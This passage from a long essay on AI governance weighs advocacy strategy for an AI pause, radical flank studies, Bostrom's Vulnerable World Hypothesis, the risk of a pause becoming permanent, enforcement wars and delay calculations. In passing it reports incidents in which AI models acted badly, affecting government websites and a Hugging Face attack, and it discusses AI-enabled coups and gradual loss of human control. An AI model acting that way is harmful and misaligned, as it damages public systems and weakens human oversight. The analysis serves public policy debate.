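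In September 2026, many politicians suddenly saw the problem, and proposals existed, but the political will to adopt them was missing. Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", according to Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing to act* (2026). The House of Representatives had four working days left before a six-week recess. One senator said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," and lawmakers evidently did not see this as one.

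The White House accord, signed 17 days after Amodei's essay, fits Friedman's account because it relies on outside audits, an idea that was already available. Six House members had proposed mandatory audits in July, and California had enacted rules for AI auditors on 9 September. There was no tested way of inspecting Chinese and American data centres, and no amount of alarm could have produced one in 17 days.

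Kingdon's theory explains the past better than it predicts when a window will open, and it describes only one country. A treaty requires windows in Washington and Beijing that overlap for long enough to negotiate, which makes preparation even more valuable. Advocates can't control when an accident happens, and certainly shouldn't want one, but by preparing they can shorten the work that follows it.

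### Saying everything or asking for what can pass

Should people who think only a worldwide halt would be enough say so, if most politicians would consider it extreme?

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thinks advocates should state the danger plainly. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that experts who mention extinction apologetically teach their listeners that the worry is embarrassing. In his experience, officials respond better when experts treat it as a serious matter that sensible people discuss. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, and Gabriel Alfour go further in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They criticise people who privately want a halt but publicly support weaker rules because a halt is outside the Overton window. They argue that if everyone does this, each person will underestimate how many others agree, and the window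 will never move.

Some evidence supports this approach. ControlAI, a campaign group, briefed British parliamentarians directly on the risk of extinction, and by December 2025 more than 100 had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Coxon's blunt posts got a bigger response from Congress than more measured warnings had. But expressing support commits a politician to very little, and neither the briefings nor the posts have led to a limit on superintelligence.

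Greenblatt, by contrast, prefers work inside AI companies, which needs much less political will than a treaty. A researcher who improves the monitoring of a company's agents reduces the risk a little whether or not any government acts, while someone who spends five years on a treaty that never happens may achieve nothing.

Greenblatt wrote this in October 2025. Within a year the heads of the leading companies were calling for a slower pace, which suggests political will can grow faster than people expect. But those calls have not yet produced a binding limit, so anyone who followed his advice has lost little so far.

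The two approaches are also easier to combine than the argument implies. Hubinger works on alignment inside Anthropic and told the public that AI could kill everyone. The petition's cautious wording attracted executives who would probably not have signed a call for a ban, while Coxon's bluntness attracted lawmakers who rarely take a strong part in debates about AI. It would be hard for advocates to reassure the public that modest rules are enough while privately believing they aren't, because anyone who found out would discount both the reassurance and the belief.

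### Do radicals help moderates?

Even an unpopular demand might be useful if it makes a milder one look reasonable. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. In a negative radical flank effect, radicals make the whole movement look unreasonable.

For *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group in the same movement, which varied. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. The researchers did not find the same benefit when the other group merely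 had a more radical agenda.

Effects outside the laboratory seem to be small. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 British people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway around London for several days in November 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The survey had no comparison group that missed the protests, so other events could explain part of the change.

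Radical tactics can also reduce support for a movement. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza (2019) had a survey under way when a protest by Spain's 15-M movement turned violent in 2011, and they estimate that the violence cut support for the movement by 12 percentage points. That drop is several times larger than the gain for Friends of the Earth, although the two studies measured different things.

These findings transfer poorly to AI. MIRI and its allies have a radical agenda but conventional tactics: they write books, draft treaties and talk to politicians. In the experiments, radical tactics helped the moderates, rather than radical agendas. So there is little reason to think that MIRI's call for a ban makes Anthropic's pacing proposals more or less popular. The experiments also don't justify violence, which would be wrong anyway and would probably discredit the people warning about AI. Finally,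 they measured what ordinary people think of campaign groups, whereas an AI agreement depends largely on two presidents.

An older experiment tested extreme demands more directly. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to take young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo, and 32% agreed. Among students who had first refused a much bigger request, to volunteer every week for two years, 56% agreed to the zoo trip. But when a different person made the smaller request, only 11% agreed. The experiment had fewer than 60 participants and measured willingness to do a favour, not support for a law. Still, it suggests that an extreme demand helps when the same person then makes a concession. A campaigner who asks for a treaty and settles for mandatory testing might therefore benefit, while a company that asks for testing after somebody else has demanded a treaty might not.

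### Lost credibility and weak measures

Frightening claims put some people off. A senior Democrat told Solender that people who bring extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. According to Business Today's *Strong chance that we could all die*, Hugging Face's chief executive wrote that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking "your AC guy about climate change", but he later offered to help with Amodei's proposals.

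*Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by late October, lawmakers and White House advisers had come to see AI executives as a political liability. One Republican senator complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Many of the complaints, however, were that executives were inconsistent, promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Amodei attended a meeting with Trump in late September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had been involved in incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials only on 8 October, and says it briefed them once its reviews were complete. A bill Anthropic was promoting also drew criticism for defining a catastrophic incident as one that causes at least 50 deaths.

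Independent campaigners can avoid most of this because they are not selling the product they warn about. But even if they correctly put the risk at 10%, there is a 90% chance that the catastrophe won't happen and they will seem to have been wrong. If it hasn't happened by 2036, Hubinger's "more than 10% within the next decade" will look far more credible than a flat prediction that everyone will die.

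Another common objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms.

The case against staying within the range of acceptable measures is strongest where a weak measure could reduce support for a stronger one. In six experiments on climate policy, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) found that participants were less likely to support a carbon tax if they could instead choose a gentle measure that enrolled households in green energy by default. The gentle measure seemed to offer a way to solve the problem without much expense. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the gentle measure would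 achieve and made the tax seem less costly, and people still supported the gentle measure as well.

The White House accord could have the same effect as the green energy default, since Trump can point to it whenever someone proposes a law. But small first steps sometimes lead to larger ones. The Montreal Protocol, for example, required governments to review the science regularly, which gave them repeated occasions to tighten its limits. An audit law with a similar review clause would be worth supporting even for someone who wants a worldwide halt. So would a law that provided for training inspectors or required companies to report accidents, because a later treaty could use the inspectors and the reports.

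Advocates therefore have little to gain from proposing only what politicians already accept. Those who believe that only a halt would be enough should say so, have a draft ready, and support lesser measures that make a halt easier to reach. They should also explain what those measures leave undone. A campaigner for an audit law, for example, could tell Congress that audits may catch a company with poor safeguards but won't stop one that passes them from building superintelligence.

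## Could the control itself do serious harm?

A halt strict enough to prevent superintelligence would give somebody the power to decide who may use the world's largest computers, and for what. Whoever holds that power could abuse it, and trying to establish it could start a war. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known argument for considering such power despite these risks.

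### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and nobody can put one back. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has been lucky not to draw one. Nuclear bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a battery, some metal and some glass had been enough to make a bomb, governments could not have kept the method secret for long or confiscated all the glass, and many cities would have been destroyed.

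The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and stop people reliably enough to prevent every individual or small group from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
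- People and states have varied motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in economic output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is much lower than extinction or permanent loss of human control.

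He describes four kinds of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Preventive policing |
| 2a | A few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have strong reasons to risk it | A nuclear stand-off in which whoever strikes first wins | Global governance |
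| 2b | Many actors each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, sometimes with policing |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people would go ahead | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth | More caution, if everyone exercises it |

Bostrom mentions a race to superintelligence as a possible Type-2a case, because caution could cost the leading developer its lead.

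Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world stable. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a disaster, though slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones can help. Changing people's motives would have to work on nearly everyone, because a few people could devastate civilization with a sufficiently destructive technology. He guesses that halving the number of people willing to do so would reduce the risk of such a catastrophe by only 5% or 10%. That leaves extremely effective policing and strong global governance.

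If one person could make a virus that kills billions, every state would have to monitor its citizens almost perfectly. A state that refused, perhaps because it valued privacy, would endanger everyone else, so other states would need a way to compel it. To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI reviews the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

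He does not say that the world should build this. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody can reasonably be confident that it is false. If it is true, that is one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, to be weighed against the dangers of doing so. But he warns against waiting for a black ball to appear, because a surveillance system would take years to build and there might be only days or hours of warning. A system built in advance and kept on standby would carry its own risk, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

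### Does the conclusion follow for AI?

For now, the hypothesis supports inspecting data centres much more than it supports watching people. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so the danger comes mainly from a few companies and states. Bostrom thinks domestic surveillance would do little about Type-2a dangers and might even make conflict between states worse. But if training becomes cheap enough for a small group to build a dangerous model, AI could become a Type-1 danger, and the case for watching everyone would be much stronger. An agreement could avoid having to choose whether to do that if researchers used the time it gave them to learn to build safe systems, and defences against unsafe ones, before training became that cheap.

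In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that the urn metaphor makes invention look random, as if governments could only react to what comes out. He would map how technologies depend on one another, find the dangerous ones early and steer research away from them. This is a sensible proposal for technologies that nobody has thought of yet. It adds less for superintelligence, which several companies openly aim to build despite knowing roughly where the danger lies. Steering them away would still take coordination.

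Ćirković also argues that repression creates enemies of civilisation. He names this effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. The effect may still not matter much. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk very little, so doubling it should not increase the risk much either.

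A more political objection is about who speaks for humanity. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, argue that calling something a threat to human survival helps justify emergency measures, and that powerful states are likely to decide what those measures are. They warn of "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which is only a possibility of future harm. Security measures against possibilities have no obvious limit. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, use the term "response risk" for the chance that experts on existential risk will recommend responses that do more harm than good, and want these judgements to be made more democratically.

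An agreement between the United States and China would be open to this objection, since the two strongest AI powers would be setting limits for everyone else. The objection is a good reason to define the agreement's powers narrowly and to give other countries a real say in how inspectors use them, but it doesn't reduce the danger from AI.

### Who would control the controllers?

Bostrom worries that global governance would create a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured a world government, that government might never allow the experiments that would show people a better alternative. Better surveillance could also protect a dictatorship from rebellion.

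An agreement that only counts and inspects chips is much harder to abuse in this way, because it needs little information about ordinary people. Bostrom suggests a further safeguard called "structured transparency". Several independent parties must consent before a monitoring system operates, and each sees only the information it needs. An AI agreement could require inspectors from rival countries to approve any order to shut down a data centre.

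The restrictions on research in MIRI's draft treaty threaten political freedom more than its limit on chips does, because a government that can monitor thousands of scientists could easily use the same powers against its critics. The research restrictions would therefore need stronger court oversight. Companies might also try to shape the rules to their own advantage, as critics accuse Anthropic of doing ("regulatory capture"), but this is less dangerous because companies don't command armies.

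Restricting companies' AI work while exempting the military could concentrate power more than restricting both. In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom warns that a national pause with an exception for military work would move AI development into secret projects, which would have less democratic oversight and might be more useful for a coup. He thinks an international ban could avoid some of this if it covered every new frontier system and inspectors could verify compliance.

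A race could concentrate power too, as Kokotajlo warns, by leaving one person in command of superintelligence.

### A pause that becomes permanent

Matthew Barnett thinks a temporary pause could easily outlast its purpose. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he puts the chance of a long, open-ended restriction at between 10% and 50%. He means legal limits that have no fixed end date, though they need not be permanent, and that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a world that left developers alone.

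He describes three ways this could happen:

- Governments could write an indefinite ban into law, as many have done with human cloning.
- They could keep extending a temporary one. Germany's closure of its nuclear plants after Fukushima began as a three-month moratorium.
- They could set safety rules so strict that they amount to a ban. American companies may legally build nuclear plants, but the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

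He expects governments to extend an AI pause by default, because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe. Governments would also be afraid to end a pause, because stockpiled chips might then let capabilities jump almost overnight.

Keeping such a pause going for decades would be difficult. Barnett cites estimates that the price of computation halves every two to three years, and that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result about every nine months. At that rate, better algorithms alone would cancel the effect of a policy that made training ten times more expensive in two and a half years. He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state, and that the habits of distrust it created could long outlast the pause. He compares this to Germany, where people in the East still vote differently from those in the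 West decades after reunification.

If governments refuse to build a police state, cheap training will probably keep the pause from becoming permanent. The worst outcome requires both an excessive fear of AI and enforcement strong enough to maintain the pause for generations. Some moratoriums have also ended quickly, including scientists' voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments.

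Barnett accepts that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe. In 2023 he thought the evidence fell well short of showing that one was imminent, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand and follow human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. The Hugging Face attack has since shown that capable models can still act badly. This weakens his reason for expecting AI to behave well by default, but not his argument about how bans persist.

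A 10% chance of a permanent pause would cancel out a ten-percentage-point reduction in the risk from AI only if the pause were as bad as extinction. Most people should count it as a smaller loss, because people living under a ban would still be alive, could still use existing AI and might one day change their minds.

Governments could reduce the danger by agreeing at the outset what evidence would end the pause, and by paying researchers to look for it. Annual reviews alone would not be enough if the limits continued whenever the reviewers were unsure, because they might always be unsure. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He thinks competition would probably end the delays, but they could continue if a single international body made the decision. Governments could also require broader agreement for each renewal after the tenth year. That would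 make the pause less likely to become permanent but more likely to end too soon.

### War over the limits

A global limit on AI needs a way to deal with countries that refuse it. Barnett compares these countries to tax havens, which survive because a country gains so much by undercutting the others. The gains from advanced AI could be far larger, so he thinks governments might have to go to war to bring every country in. Bostrom adds that an agreement could cause conflict when its members accuse one another of cheating, and that a campaign for a pause might intensify competition by convincing governments that AI is important.

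The danger depends mostly on who refuses the limit. A small country that relies on imported chips could not do much if the exporters stopped selling to it, so nobody would need to bomb anything. Neither the United States nor China could be forced this way, because each has nuclear weapons and a large stock of chips. Both would have to prefer a limit to a race for it to bind them.

Enforcement could easily do more harm than good. Suppose that destroying a suspected secret project carries a 10% chance of nuclear war, and that the project, if it is real, has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the intelligence has a 50% chance of being right, the strike removes ten percentage points of AI risk and adds ten points of war risk. If the intelligence has only a 25% chance of being right, the strike removes just five points of AI risk. The two outcomes are not equally bad, since a nuclear war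 might leave survivors who could rebuild, but no government should be confident in its estimate of either risk.

An unlimited race or threats of sabotage could also lead to war. A treaty can make war less likely than either would by setting out in advance how countries will investigate an alarm. It could, for example, require members to allow an inspection within a few days and to suspend the suspected work during the inspection.

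### What people lose by waiting

The benefits of superintelligence, if it is safe, might include cures for most diseases and for ageing itself. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch of superintelligence, everyone's yearly chance of dying would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, and life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now is better than never launching when

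(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The choice is usually between launching now and launching later, so he also accounts for safety progress. The table shows some of the waiting times that maximise average life expectancy.

| Fall in AI risk each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
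|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the remaining risk | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

These results depend heavily on what people value. In the table, a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year. If people instead value each future year 3% less than the one before it, the best wait for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be much better than life now, people should usually accept more risk to reach it sooner. Giving extra weight to those who are badly off has a similar effect, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait.

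The calculation also treats raising the average as if it served everyone. Bostrom notes that *x* could stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, the simplest model would approve a launch certain to kill 96% of humanity, because the other 4% would live long enough to raise the average from 40 years to 56. Hardly anyone would accept that bargain on behalf of other people. Bostrom says that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy, but the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for speeding up. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

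### When does another year stop being worth it?

A simpler calculation sets the yearly risk from everything else against the yearly fall in AI risk. Suppose that launching superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, that a year of safety work would reduce this by a tenth, to 18%, and that a safe superintelligence would end all other risks. Launching now gives an 80% chance of success. Launching in a year gives

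(1 − *b*) × 82%

where *b* is the chance that something else goes fatally wrong during the year. The two are equal when *b* is about 2.4%.

If *b* is 0.1%, which is Carlsmith's assumption for existential catastrophes from other causes, waiting raises the chance of success to 81.9%. If *b* is 2.5%, which is the average person's yearly chance of dying in Bostrom's model, waiting lowers it slightly, to just under 80%. So the same year of delay is good for the survival of civilisation but slightly bad for the average person alive today.

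More generally, if each year of work removes a fraction *f* of the remaining AI risk, another year is worthwhile as long as that risk is above

*b* / (*b* + *f* − *b* × *f*)

| Yearly risk from other causes | AI risk falls 1% a year | AI risk falls 10% a year | AI risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Wait until it is 9% | Wait until it is 1% | Wait until it is 0.2% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
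| 2.5% | 72% | 20% | 5% |

If AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, someone who cares only about the survival of civilisation should wait nearly 30 years, while someone who counts only the lives of people alive today should hardly wait at all. Much of the disagreement about how long to pause is therefore about whose interests count, which better forecasts will not settle. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could become a reasonable gamble for humanity as a whole. The middle column shows how this can happen if other risks are around 0.5% a year.

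The other risks may also change during a pause. Bostrom thinks AI slightly weaker than AGI could make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people design new biological weapons. If that raised the yearly risk from 0.1% to 1%, the break-even point in the middle column would rise from 1% to 9%, and the best pause would be much shorter. A medical breakthrough that did not depend on superintelligence would make waiting easier for people alive today. Governments that want a long pause therefore have good reason to spend heavily on medicine and pandemic defences while it lasts.

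### What a working agreement would leave in place

Even if everyone kept an agreement to control AI, the misuse of existing models would remain a serious danger. Governments cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, and criminals may find new uses for it even if no one develops a more advanced one. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million might belong to the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. That would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. If a model and the necessary equipment enabled just one in a thousand of them to build a terrible weapon, about eight people could do so.

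Preventing this requires controls on the other things an attacker needs. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that fewer people would need their own machines, and that laboratories could check their staff's backgrounds. Better outbreak detection and air filtration would limit the damage if an attack succeeded. To prevent cyberattacks, software companies need to find and fix flaws before criminals can exploit them. A pause would give defenders time to catch up with a fixed set of models.

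A government could also use AI to seize power at home while keeping its promises to other countries. It might not need superintelligence, since existing AI can help monitor a population. An agreement that gave officials the location of every large group of chips would also make those chips easier to take over. Some people would still be in charge, so this is not strictly a loss of human control, but nearly everyone else could permanently lose their say over the future.

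Inspections that check only the size of training runs would miss this. Countries would also need laws on who may give orders to powerful AI systems, and their courts and legislatures would need to be able to see how officials use them. No single leader should be able to change a system's instructions in secret, and developers could train models to refuse plainly illegal orders. A treaty could require members to have such safeguards, but a government planning a coup would be the least likely to report honestly on them, so protection would have to come mainly from people inside the country.

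The slowest danger is that people lose influence without anyone deciding that they should. A company that lets AI make more of its decisions may outcompete one that waits for its managers, and governments may feel the same pressure from their rivals. Each step could be reasonable on its own, as in Bostrom's Type-2b cases, in which many people each gain a little from something that harms everyone. He guesses that a gain of less than 1% of income might tempt half the population. A pause in frontier development would slow this loss of influence by keeping AI from getting better at more jobs, but companies would keep finding uses for the AI they already had.

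To keep their influence, people would need rules about which decisions a person must make, and enough practice to take over when an AI system fails or has to be switched off. They would also need political power and income that did not depend on employers needing their work. Countries might have to adopt some of these rules together, because a country that kept people in charge could otherwise fall behind. Keeping that influence would be especially hard under Plan A, in which people hand over control to trusted AI systems in 2040. By then, people might depend on those systems too heavily to refuse the handover.
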